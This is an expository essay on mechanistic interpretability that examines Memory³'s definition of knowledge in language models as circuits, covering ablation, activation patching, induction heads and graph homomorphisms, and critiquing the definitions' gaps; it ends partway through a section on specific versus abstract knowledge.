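# Defining knowledge in language models as circuits: specific and abstract knowledge

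## Why is a model's behaviour not enough to say what it knows?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text by computing how likely each possible continuation is. People say that such a model knows that Beijing is the capital of China, or knows how to multiply, but the network contains billions of numbers adjusted by training, called parameters, rather than a readable list of facts. Saying what the model knows therefore requires a definition of knowledge, which can be based either on the model's answers or on what happens inside the model while it produces them.

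Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Memory³*, chose to look inside. They proposed that a piece of knowledge is a circuit, roughly a pattern of internal computation that recurs when the model processes many different texts. Most of the team worked at the Institute for Advanced Algorithms Research in Shanghai. The paper dates from July 2024, and Yang and colleagues published it in the *Journal of Machine Learning* that September. Their purpose was to save money. Training packs everything a model knows into its parameters, and an ordinary model then runs all of those parameters for every word it produces. Yang and colleagues wanted to move some of the knowledge into a cheaper store outside the network, and they wrote the total cost as

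$$\sum_{k}\min_{m}\left[\text{cost}_{\text{write}}(k,m)+n_k\,\text{cost}_{\text{read}}(k,m)\right]$$

where $k$ runs over pieces of knowledge, $m$ over the places where one could store a piece, and $n_k$ is the number of times the model will use it. The sum makes sense only if knowledge comes in countable pieces, and nobody can move a piece without knowing where it begins and ends. The definitions exist to settle that. Yang and colleagues call them "heuristic definitions instead of fully rigorous ones", and tell readers who mainly want the results that they can skip most of the theory.

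### From "The capital of China is" to "Beijing"

Most of today's chat assistants run on a kind of neural network called a transformer. Given the prompt "The capital of China is", a transformer splits the text into tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). Suppose each of the five words in the prompt is one token. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises the five vectors, one layer at a time. The vector at one position and one layer is called a hidden vector. The sequence of hidden vectors at one position, from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream at that position.

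Layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write one layer (leaving out a rescaling step) as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1}+\text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell+\text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

so the final vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers wrote along the way. This is why it makes sense to ask what any single component contributed.

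The attention term comes from attention heads, which move information between positions. At each position, a head computes weights over only that position and earlier ones, and adds a mix of information from them according to those weights. A head at "is" can thus bring in information from "China". The other term comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately and consists of neurons, often thousands per layer. Each neuron uses the hidden vector to compute one number, which measures how strongly some pattern is present, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "is" into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and "Beijing" gets the highest. For a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again.

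Yang and colleagues describe two ways a model can complete "The capital of China is" with "Beijing", both from earlier research. In one, general-purpose attention heads carry "capital" and "China" to the position of "is", where one or a few neurons turn the combination into "Beijing". The other uses only attention heads. One head responds to "capital" by raising the scores of Paris, Beijing and other capitals, and another responds to "China" by raising the scores of "panda" and "Beijing". Only "Beijing" gets both increases. A model may use the two routes together, and someone who sees only the answer cannot tell which route or routes produced it.

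### Ablation, patching and circuits

Researchers find out which parts of a model matter by intervening on them. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching a part off, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many texts, and measuring how the output changes. If zeroing one neuron at the word "is" ruins the prediction of "Beijing" while zeroing its neighbours has no effect, the prediction depended on that neuron.

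Ablation, however, doesn't distinguish between the kinds of information a part of the model carries. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that the prompt "The Colosseum is in" carries several kinds: the text is English, it states a fact about a location, and the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a part does damage if the part carries any of these. Activation patching is more selective because it changes only what differs between two prompts. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting, say, the output of one MLP layer with the saved value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that layer carries information about which landmark it is. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence as the first prompt would instead locate the parts that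 carry information about the language.

Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". Nothing else in the network matters. Patching values from a run on random words into the "Nobel Peace" run breaks the answer whether the patch replaces the head, the neuron or the vectors of the two words, so all of them are necessary. Patching "Nobel Peace" values into the random-word run shows that only the neuron is sufficient to restore "Prize" by itself, since the copied "Nobel" has no effect without "Peace". An experiment that patches in only one direction can therefore miss part of the circuit.

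A circuit usually means the part of a model's computation graph that is causally responsible for some behaviour. The graph represents the computation, usually with attention heads and MLP layers as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. Yang and colleagues use the term in a less familiar sense, to mean an equivalence-class circuit, which is a whole class of matching subgraphs from runs on many texts.

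### Knowledge as a pattern of answers

Yang and colleagues first consider defining knowledge without looking inside the network, as a relation between a pattern in the input and a pattern in the output. For example, if the recent text contains "China" and "capital", the model produces "Beijing". If the text is an arithmetic expression, the model produces the result. If it has the form "[a][b] … [a]", for any tokens [a] and [b], the model produces "[b]". This definition is appealing because older language models called n-grams were little more than tables of such relations, which gave the likely next word after each short run of words. A modern model looks like an n-gram with looser patterns and several steps of computation in place of the lookup.

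Yang and colleagues point out that a model that completes "123 × 456 =" with "56088" may have calculated the product or looked it up in a stored table. The relation between input and output is the same in both cases, but we would want to say that only the model that calculates knows arithmetic. They therefore define a piece of knowledge as the relation plus the circuit that produces it.

Philosophers have for decades used examples in which different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes Ned Block's imagined machine from 1981, now known as a Blockhead, which imitates Block's aunt in conversation by looking up replies in a table. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) discusses Gareth Evans's toy language, which has ten names and ten predicates, and so a hundred sentences. One speaker might understand the sentences through the meanings of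 the twenty words and a rule for combining them, while another might rely on a separate axiom for each sentence. The two speakers would agree on every sentence.

### Would unseen sums settle it?

Evans's language is finite and arithmetic is not, which suggests a reply to Yang and colleagues. We can test a model on problems whose answers could not all be stored in a table. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12, for example, has no entry for 13 × 12. A large network might conceivably store the products of all 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, but no network could store the products of all the pairs of twenty-digit numbers, of which there are about $8\times10^{39}$. If a model reliably multiplied random twenty-digit numbers, we would know from its behaviour alone that it was not looking up whole answers. Yang and colleagues' objection is therefore too strong as a claim about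 whole-answer tables.

Small models allow a cleaner test because the experimenter controls their training data. *Assign and Add* (2026) trained models on varying fractions of the 3,481 possible addition pairs in its task. Once the training set included about a quarter of the pairs, the models could also solve pairs they had not seen. It is harder to be sure that a question is new to a model trained on web text. Barez and colleagues note that test material leaks into training data and is increasingly hard to keep out. Questions that use long random numbers avoid most of this problem.

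Wrong answers can also be evidence of how a model adds. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked commercial models from 2024 and 2025 to add random pairs of numbers up to 100 digits long, with 10,000 sums per model. In most of the wrong answers, the model had either misaligned the two numbers or made a mistake on a borderline carry, for instance by carrying a one from a column that summed to 9. These two kinds of mistake made up 92.4% of the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% of those of Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. They look like slips in column-by-column addition, and a table of whole answers would not produce them. A version of Gemini with access to code execution usually took a third route to the right answer, writing a short Python script and reporting its output, so the addition happened outside the network.

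Behaviour can show that a model isn't using a plain table of stored answers, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model uses instead. The model in *Too Big to Think* (2025) solved single-digit problems it had never seen, such as 5 + 7, without error, yet scored 0% on addition when the inputs ranged from 0 to 19. It had neither a bare list of answers nor a general procedure. Even the schoolbook method of multiplication combines stored answers with a procedure. Working out 123 × 456 on paper takes nine lookups in the single-digit table, plus a routine for shifting and carrying. Success on a new sum therefore shows little more than that the model did not store the whole answer. Models can also calculate in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks trained on the same task, addition that wraps round as on a clock face, learned different algorithms depending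 on details of their design.

There is a deeper version of the worry, which Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, borrow from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their record fits addition, and it fits equally well an operation Kripke called quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x,y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

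Testing 68 + 57 rules out this rival rule, but not others that differ from addition only at larger numbers. Because every test set is finite, some rival will always fit the results. Barman and colleagues conclude that good results on held-out questions, even deliberately unusual ones, do not establish that a model has learned the rule. Such rivals are less far-fetched for networks than for people. In their experiments, models added almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers.

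Examining a model's internals can rule out some explanations that fit its behaviour. A network that computed quus would need some part that registers whether a number has reached 57. An intervention might find that part, but no list of small sums could. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a similar case by training small transformers on a task in which one cue meant "copy the token that followed this one earlier in the prompt" and another meant "ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised mapping". In six trained models, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, have the same output probabilities for every input at a chosen delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell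 them apart, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Nobody can intervene on every possible prompt, though, so inspection can't rule out every rival explanation.

Another result from He and colleagues is more awkward for the proposal. They examined three Qwen2.5 models, each at least 99.9% accurate at recalling countries' capitals. They replaced the outputs of a few heads at the last token with those from a prompt about a different country, and looked for the smallest set of heads that made the model switch to the other capital more than 90% of the time. The 1.5-billion-parameter model needed two heads, and the 0.5- and 3-billion-parameter models needed three. The models behaved nearly the same on this task but used different mechanisms, as Yang and colleagues would expect. Yet it would be odd to say that the 1.5-billion-parameter model knows something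 different about China from the other two. The difference between calculating and looking up matters to us largely because it affects what the model will answer next, and the difference between two heads and three may have no such effect.

A defender of the behavioural definition could argue that knowledge is the whole pattern of answers a model would give, including to questions nobody has asked, and that the mechanism is only our best evidence about that pattern. The multiplication example does not refute this view. But Yang and colleagues wanted to cut knowledge out of a network and save it on a disk, which no one can do with an unlimited pattern of possible answers. They therefore had to specify which heads and neurons are involved, and on which tokens they act. Their argument seems far stronger as an engineering requirement than as a claim about what knowing is.

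## How does the proposal define a piece of knowledge?

Yang and colleagues define a piece of knowledge in stages. They start with a graph of everything a model computes on one text, then give a rule for matching parts of such graphs across texts, and finally define when a family of matching parts counts as a piece of knowledge. The journal version renumbers Definitions 1 to 5 as 2.1 to 2.5 without changing their substance.

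One of the proposal's main examples is the induction head, which completes "[a][b] … [a]" with "[b]". Researchers understand it better than almost any other mechanism in language models, so it is a good test of each definition.

### How an induction head copies

In the text "lamp tiger and lamp tiger", with each word treated as one token, nothing about English suggests that "tiger" should follow "lamp". But a model that has read the first four words can still predict the fifth by checking what followed "lamp" earlier.

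In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out how small transformers with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs do this. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and writes information about that earlier token into the residual stream. The vector at the first "tiger" then includes the information that "lamp" came just before. At the second "lamp", a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to the first "tiger" and copy it, which raises the score of "tiger" as the next token.

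One layer would not be enough. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the first "tiger" and the second "lamp" have no information in common until the first head has run. They also studied how the mechanism forms during training in a simplified two-layer network, which receives pairs of items and labels and must then supply the label for one of the items. They proved that, under certain assumptions, training can move this network's weights in only 19 independent directions, and in practice only three mattered. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the right label, and the third outputs that label. When they froze everything except those three, the induction head still formed, slightly sooner than before.

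Researchers use the name "induction head" differently. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use it only for the second head in the pair, which they identify by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. Yang and colleagues use it for the pair.

### Definition 1: one graph for one text

Let the text be $\mathbf t=(t_0,\dots,t_n)$. The model takes $t_0$ to $t_{n-1}$ as input and predicts the next token at each position, so its targets are $t_1$ to $t_n$. For "lamp tiger and lamp tiger", $n$ is 4. The model has $L$ blocks, each an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Yang and colleagues number blocks and positions from zero.

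The nodes of the graph are the hidden vectors. At position $i$, $x_i^{2l}$ is the vector just before the attention layer of block $l$, $x_i^{2l+1}$ is the vector just before the MLP layer of the same block, and $x_i^{2L}$ is the final output. The superscript is the node's depth. There are two types of edge:

$$e^{l,h}_{i,j}:\;x_i^{2l}\to x_j^{2l+1}\quad(i\le j),\qquad\qquad e^{l,m}_{i}:\;x_i^{2l+1}\to x_i^{2l+2}$$

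An attention edge $e^{l,h}_{i,j}$ stands for head $h$ of block $l$ bringing information from position $i$ to position $j$. An MLP edge $e^{l,m}_i$ stands for neuron $m$ of block $l$ acting at position $i$. Even a short text produces a large graph. GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons. For the four input words "lamp tiger and lamp", its graph has 100 nodes, 1,440 attention edges and 147,456 MLP edges, and the induction head uses two of these edges.

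Each edge has a weight, which measures how much it matters to the model's predictions. Yang and colleagues offer two formulas:

$$\mathcal L-\mathcal L\big|_{a=0}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the attention score or neuron activation that belongs to the edge, and $\mathcal L$ is the log-likelihood of the targets, which is the log of the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually come next. The first formula is an ablation. If setting $a$ to zero cuts the probability of the final "tiger" from 0.8 to 0.2 and changes nothing else, the weight is $\ln 0.8-\ln 0.2\approx1.39$. The second is a gradient, which measures how fast $\mathcal L$ changes when $a$ changes slightly. It takes much less compute, since one backward pass gives the gradients for all the edges, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each.

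The two formulas can give very different weights. Suppose $\mathcal L=-\ln(1+e^{-10a})$ and $a=1$. Ablation gives a weight of about 0.69, while the gradient is about 0.0005. The model already gives the right token a probability close to 1, so a small change to $a$ barely changes that probability, but removing $a$ would halve it. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses a compromise called integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path between two inputs. Yang and colleagues allow either formula, so an edge may count as important under one and negligible under the other.

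Definition 1 is also unclear about what an attention score is. A head first computes a raw score for each position it can see, then converts the raw scores into shares that add up to one. Setting a share to zero stops the head from attending to that position, but setting a raw score to zero doesn't, because a raw score of zero still becomes a positive share. So the ablation formula only makes sense for shares. The distinction also matters when tracing which earlier components cause a head to attend where it does. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces these components and reports that an older method based on raw scores included spurious ones.

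### What goes in and what comes out

Definition 1 also associates input and output tokens with a subgraph $S$. A token $t_i$ is part of the associated input $\mathbf t_{\text{in}}(S)$ if $\lVert\nabla_{x_i^0}a\rVert$ is large for some edge in $S$, meaning that a small change to the token's starting vector would noticeably change one of the attention scores or activations in the subgraph. A token is part of the associated output $\mathbf t_{\text{out}}(S)$ if some edge in $S$ has a large effect on the log-likelihood of that token alone, by either formula.

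For the lamp text, the associated output is the final "tiger". Yang and colleagues give the associated input of an induction head as "[a][b] … [a]", which here means "lamp tiger … lamp". It isn't clear that their rule produces this input, and they don't discuss the problem. The second head attends to the first "tiger" because of the mark left by "lamp". If "tiger" were replaced with "spoon", the head would attend to the same position but copy "spoon". Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends and what it carries are completely separable, and the rule for associated inputs tests only where it attends. The first "tiger" might still qualify for incidental reasons, such as the way a particular model encodes positions. If it doesn't, the input is just "lamp … lamp", and the input-output pair doesn't show that the model copied anything. Counting the content a head carries as well as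 its attention score would solve this.

### Why does every token position get its own copy of the network?

The graph contains "one copy of the Transformer architecture at each time step". Most circuit research uses a more compact graph with one node per component, such as "attention head 10 at layer 6". A compact graph of the lamp text could show that the two heads matter, but not that one links "lamp" to "tiger" and the other links "tiger" to the second "lamp". Yang and colleagues want a circuit to identify the right heads and neurons at the right tokens, and the tokens are the most important part of a circuit for copying.

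Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured what a compact graph loses by adding up each connection's scores across positions. A connection that helps at one position and does equal harm at another gets a total score of zero and looks useless. One task tested GPT-2 Small on sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Adding up the scores changed 17.1% of the top 1% of connections, compared with 3.9% when they switched to a different sample of sentences. On another task, which asks the model to continue "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", circuits that kept positions separate matched the model about as well as circuits that did not, with orders of magnitude fewer connections.

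Separate positions only partly solve this problem for Yang and colleagues' weights. $\mathcal L$ covers every target in the text, so an edge that makes one later token more likely and another less likely can still get a weight near zero.

Keeping positions separate also makes texts harder to compare, because position 3 holds the second "lamp" in one text and something unrelated in the next. To handle this, Haklay and colleagues label stretches of text by role, so "War" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. Their method requires the roles to come in the same order in every sentence. Yang and colleagues line up two texts by the pattern of edges, without using labels.

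### Definition 2: when do two subgraphs match?

A homomorphism from a subgraph $S_1$ to a subgraph $S_2$ sends each node of $S_1$ to a node of $S_2$ under three rules:

- A node at a given depth goes to a node at the same depth.
- Two nodes at the same position go to nodes that also share a position.
- If an edge on a certain head or neuron joins two nodes, an edge on the same head or neuron joins the nodes they go to.

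Now take a second text, "she typed river button and then river button". The repeated word "river" stands at positions 2 and 6, whereas "lamp" stands at positions 0 and 3. Suppose the model's previous-token head is head 3 of block 4 and its copying head is head 7 of block 5. In the lamp text the two edges are $e^{4,3}_{0,1}$ and $e^{5,7}_{1,3}$. In the river text they are $e^{4,3}_{2,3}$ and $e^{5,7}_{3,6}$. The mapping is:

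| Node in the lamp text | Node in the river text | Role |
|---|---|---|
| $x_0^{8}$, first "lamp" | $x_2^{8}$, first "river" | start of the head 3 edge |
| $x_1^{9}$, first "tiger" | $x_3^{9}$, first "button" | end of the head 3 edge |
| $x_1^{10}$, first "tiger" | $x_3^{10}$, first "button" | start of the head 7 edge |
| $x_3^{11}$, second "lamp" | $x_6^{11}$, second "river" | end of the head 7 edge |

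The mapping sends every node to a node at the same depth. Only two nodes of the lamp subgraph share a position, $x_1^9$ and $x_1^{10}$, and they map to $x_3^9$ and $x_3^{10}$, which share position 3. Both edges map to edges of the same heads. The mapping therefore meets all three rules, and reading the table from right to left gives a homomorphism in the other direction.

Homomorphisms are needed in both directions because a homomorphism can send several nodes to one, so a mapping in only one direction can connect subgraphs that work quite differently. For example, suppose head 3 sometimes attends from a token to itself. A homomorphism can map an edge from one position to the next onto this self-edge by sending both positions to the same position. It can't map the self-edge back, because both ends of the self-edge share a position and must be sent to the same place.

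Because nodes can merge, subgraphs match regardless of how many times a pair occurred earlier, as they should. In "lamp tiger or lamp tiger and lamp", the pair "lamp tiger" occurs twice before the last "lamp", and the second head may attend to both copies of "tiger". That subgraph has four edges. Merging the copies maps it onto the two-edge version, and the two-edge version fits inside it, so the two match.

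However, the rules don't account for distance. A pair of edges in which head 3 attends two tokens back instead of one still matches the lamp subgraph in both directions. This could happen in practice, since the first-layer head that Elhage and colleagues examined attended mostly to the previous token but also, to a lesser extent, to the token two back. The phrase "the word just before" is essential to how we would describe an induction head, but the matching rule doesn't capture it.

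Under the third rule, two pairs of heads in a model do not match even if they copy in the same way, so the model has two pieces of knowledge where most people would see one. Nor can the rule match circuits across the three Qwen models that recalled capitals with two or three heads, because no homomorphism connects different models. Yang and colleagues accept this. They call their definition extrinsic, meaning that it depends on a particular model, and suggest using the latest ChatGPT or Claude as the reference.

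### Definition 3: four conditions on a circuit

Yang and colleagues define a circuit, for a particular model and distribution of texts, as an "equivalence class" $\mathcal K$ of subgraphs that meets four conditions. First, a random text must have a positive probability of containing one of the subgraphs. Second, all the subgraphs must be homomorphic to each other. Third, every edge in every subgraph must have a non-negligible weight. Fourth, the pairs $(\mathbf t_{\text{in}}(S),\mathbf t_{\text{out}}(S))$ must "share some interpretable meaning" across the class. They call each circuit a piece of knowledge (Definition 4), which is specific or abstract depending mainly on how much its output varies.

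The induction head easily meets the first condition because ordinary text contains many repeated names and phrases. The table above shows that it meets the second for the lamp and river texts, and the same mapping works for any other pair of positions. If the first "tiger" counts as input, the pairs also share an obvious meaning, namely that the output repeats whatever followed the earlier occurrence.

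Checking the third requires an experiment. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test on artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted tokens at chance level when the output of all induction heads was set to zero. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference.

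This is good evidence that induction heads matter, but the condition concerns a single edge on a single text. A model with ten copying heads might perform just as well when one of them fails, because the other nine still supply the answer. Each edge would then have a negligible weight even though the heads together produce the answer, and no circuit would meet the condition. Ablating groups of edges would reveal the heads' combined effect, but Definition 1 gives weights only to single edges.

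The sign of the weight also matters. In the text "lamp tiger and lamp shade", the induction head still raises the probability of "tiger", which makes "shade" less likely. Removing the edge would improve the prediction, so the edge's weight is large and negative. If "non-negligible" refers only to size, this text belongs to the class and its associated output is "shade", even though the circuit made that word less likely. Yang and colleagues presumably intend to count only edges that help.

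### Definition 5: realizations

A text is a realization of a piece of knowledge $\mathcal K$ if its computation graph contains a subgraph in $\mathcal K$. The text has to include the answer because the weights depend on the actual next tokens. For example, "Lamp tiger and lamp" alone has no next token to compare with the induction head's prediction at the last step.

Yang and colleagues say only that a text in which a pair of tokens recurs "can be" a realization of the induction head. The hedge is necessary because a model might complete a second mention of "Barack" with "Obama" because it learned the name in training, with almost no help from copying. A model can also copy in more than one way. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that some heads copy individual tokens while others copy whole words or concepts, and that the two groups work independently.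 Ablating the token-copying heads made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. The form of a text therefore can't determine whether it is a realization, because that depends on how the model processes it.

### Can circuits account for everything a model computes?

Definitions 1 to 5 allow for a model in which a few tidy circuits sit among a mass of computation that fits no pattern. Yang and colleagues rule this out by assumption. They suppose that there is a set of circuits such that, for a random text with computation graph $G$, the following holds with probability 1:

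$$G_{\text{non-negligible}}=\bigcup_i S_i,\qquad S_i\in\mathcal K_i$$

The left side is the part of the graph formed by edges with non-negligible weights. The right side is a union of subgraphs, each belonging to a circuit in the set. If this completeness assumption is true, a model is "nothing more than a collection of specific and abstract knowledges".

A single edge could refute the claim that the equation holds with probability 1. Suppose the edge matters on some text that the distribution can produce, but no matching class of subgraphs containing the edge has a shared meaning. The equation then fails on that text, which has a positive probability.

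Franco and colleagues' results suggest where to look for such edges. They used 100 sentences of the "Mary and John" type to trace the internal signals that cause attention heads to attend where they do. One language model wrote a short description of each signal from texts where the signal was strong, and a judge model tested whether the description fitted those texts better than random ones. This test was meant only to separate signal from noise. Descriptions passed it for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models.

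This result doesn't refute the assumption. A signal may have a meaning that the language model failed to describe. Yang and colleagues also require a meaning only for a circuit's input and output, so a signal that means nothing on its own could still be part of a meaningful circuit. But the result gives no reason to expect that every edge belongs to such a circuit.

### Edges the graph leaves out

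The two edges of the induction head do not form a path. In the lamp text, the first edge ends at $x_1^9$ and the second begins at $x_1^{10}$. In the model, the residual stream carries the information from "lamp" between these vectors through a skip connection. Definition 1 has no edge for this connection, so only MLP edges can link the two vectors.

An MLP edge added to complete the path would often represent a computation the model doesn't perform. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in models with no MLPs, and Muşat and colleagues left MLPs out of their models because they were "neither necessary nor useful for the task at hand". In a model that has MLPs, the added edge might have a negligible weight, in which case the circuit would fail the third condition.

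For the induction head, this is mostly a flaw in the drawing. The weights come from running the real model, including its skip connections, and the rule about shared positions links the two edges. Suppose that in some text head 3 acts between positions 0 and 1 and head 7 acts between positions 4 and 6. These edges do not match the lamp subgraph in both directions, because $x_1^9$ and $x_1^{10}$ must go to nodes that share a position. The rule also works for heads in non-adjacent blocks. Yang and colleagues place the second head in the next block, while Olsson and colleagues require only that the two heads be in different layers.

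The missing edges matter more when a prediction relies only on skip connections. Elhage and colleagues describe a direct path on which a token's starting vector travels along the residual stream to the output without passing through any head or neuron. They say this path often helps models predict common pairs, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A prediction made this way uses no edge in Yang and colleagues' graph, so under that definition no piece of knowledge produces it. The completeness assumption could still hold without counting this computation, because it covers only edges.

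Haklay and colleagues' graph avoids both problems. Its nodes are heads, MLPs, token embeddings (the starting vectors) and outputs. An edge joins two components at the same position when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the stream. The previous-token head connects directly to the copying head, and the embedding of "Barack" connects directly to the output. Yang and colleagues could adopt a graph like this without giving up the rest of their proposal.

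### How large is non-negligible?

Yang and colleagues set no threshold for a non-negligible weight. An edge that raises the probability of "tiger" from 0.2 to 0.8 has a weight of 1.39, and one that raises it from 0.79 to 0.80 has a weight of about 0.013. The first edge surely counts, but the definition doesn't settle whether the second does. The choice of threshold affects which texts belong to a class and even which classes exist.

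Everyone who looks for circuits has this problem. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) notes that the circuit a search returns can be highly sensitive to the threshold and the performance measure. It partly avoids choosing a threshold by scoring every edge instead of declaring edges in or out. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tried keeping the top 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30% of components for each input, and used a second threshold to combine the results from 1,000 inputs into one circuit. Yang and colleagues could use either approach, but the first wouldn't give a yes-or-no answer to whether a model has a given piece of knowledge, and the second would give an answer that depends on the percentage chosen.

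### Who decides what counts as a meaning?

Whether a class meets the fourth condition is a matter of judgment. Franco and colleagues used a language model to decide, and a person might decide differently. A lenient judge could accept almost any class, since even "a question followed by its answer" could count as a meaning.

The condition also fits badly with the phrase "equivalence class". An equivalence relation sorts things into groups that do not overlap. Matching in both directions does this because every subgraph matches itself, and if $S_1$ matches $S_2$ and $S_2$ matches $S_3$, chaining the mappings shows that $S_1$ matches $S_3$. Sharing a meaning does not always carry over in this way. "The capital of France is Paris" is about capitals, like "the capital of Peru is Lima", and about France, like "the French for bread is pain", but the sentences about Lima and bread have little in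 common. If the subgraphs behind all three match, the Paris sentence could belong with either of the others, and Definition 3 does not determine which.

If pieces of knowledge overlapped, the cost formula that motivated the theory would count the shared computation more than once. For example, it would count the Paris computation twice if that computation belonged to two pieces.

In principle, a stricter criterion could replace the judge in the fourth condition. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formally defines interpretations and when two of them are equivalent, and proves results linking this equivalence to the similarity of the networks' internal representations. Yang and colleagues might be able to use something similar, but they would first have to say what form a circuit's meaning takes.

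### How large must a class be?

Yang and colleagues aim to break the model's computations into "smaller, recurring parts", but Definition 3 does not require the parts to be small or to recur. The positive-probability condition does not ensure that they recur, because every text that the distribution can produce has a positive probability, however tiny.

Suppose, then, that we take one text, keep every edge with a non-negligible weight, and put the resulting subgraph in a class by itself. The text has a positive probability. The subgraph matches itself, its edges are non-negligible by construction, and a single input-output pair trivially shares a meaning with itself as long as it has one. The class meets all four conditions. Doing the same for every text gives a set of circuits that covers everything, so completeness comes out true almost by definition, and no experiment could refute it.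 (Tiny classes would distort the line between specific and abstract knowledge as well, since a class of one has only one output.)

Perhaps "equivalence class" means that a class must contain every subgraph that matches its members. This rules out most classes with only one member, but it causes a problem when one neuron serves several unrelated functions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that neurons can do this, and it is one of their reasons for not identifying knowledge with a set of parameters. Suppose a neuron helps to produce "Beijing" in some texts and a closing bracket in others. The edges for that neuron all match each other, so they would all belong to one class. That class has no shared meaning, so the Beijing circuit would not count as a circuit. Adding the attention edges that bring in "China" and "capital" might separate the two uses, but Yang and colleagues' example of a fact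 stored in a neuron uses only the edge for the neuron.

Rai and colleagues faced this question in practice. Their method groups texts on which the model seems to compute in a similar way, then looks for one circuit per group. It is one of the closest existing procedures to Definition 3. They also tested whether variants of a task share a mechanism by finding a circuit on one variant and trying it on another. For sequences of the form "[a][b] … [a]", the circuits worked in both directions for all nine pairs of variants, across three models. Across all four of their tasks, the circuits did so for only 43 of 136 pairs. By this test copying is one mechanism, and Yang and colleagues chose an unusually favourable example. Yet when Rai and colleagues ran the grouping method on a mixture of copying and "Mary and John" sentences in GPT-2 Small, it divided the copying texts into three groups.

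So whether GPT-2 Small has one piece of knowledge about copying or three depends on the procedure. Rai and colleagues treat their groups as hypotheses to test and say that the result depends on choices such as the number of groups. Yang and colleagues could repair their definition by requiring each class to be as large as possible while keeping a shared meaning, and to appear in a minimum share of texts. They would still have to choose that minimum and who or what judges meaning.

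## What makes a piece of knowledge specific or abstract?

Definition 4 sorts circuits by their inputs and outputs. Yang and colleagues call a circuit $\mathcal K$ specific knowledge if it passes two tests across all of its subgraphs $S$:

- The associated inputs $\mathbf t_{\text{in}}(S)$ share some interpretable meaning.
- The associated outputs $\mathbf t_{\text{out}}(S)$ are the same, or "differ by at most a small fraction of tokens".

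Every other circuit is abstract knowledge, including one that fails only one of the two tests. Neither test concerns the computation between input and output.

### Four cases from the paper

The standard example of specific knowledge is the neuron that helps produce "Beijing". Its circuit is the class of one-edge subgraphs $e_i^{l,m}$, where block $l$ and neuron $m$ are fixed and position $i$ varies from text to text. The circuit's inputs are always "China" and "capital" and its output is always "Beijing", so it passes both tests.

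An n-gram such as "United States of America" also passes, with "United States of" as the input and "America" as the output. Yang and colleagues say that a straightforward construction turns every n-gram into specific knowledge, but they don't give the construction, and it may not always work. For example, common pairs that a model predicts over the direct path have no circuit to label. Most entries in n-gram tables also have several continuations. "United" can lead to "States", "Kingdom" or "Nations", and if one neuron raises the scores of all three, its output varies and its circuit is abstract.

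The induction head is abstract because the token it copies can be anything.

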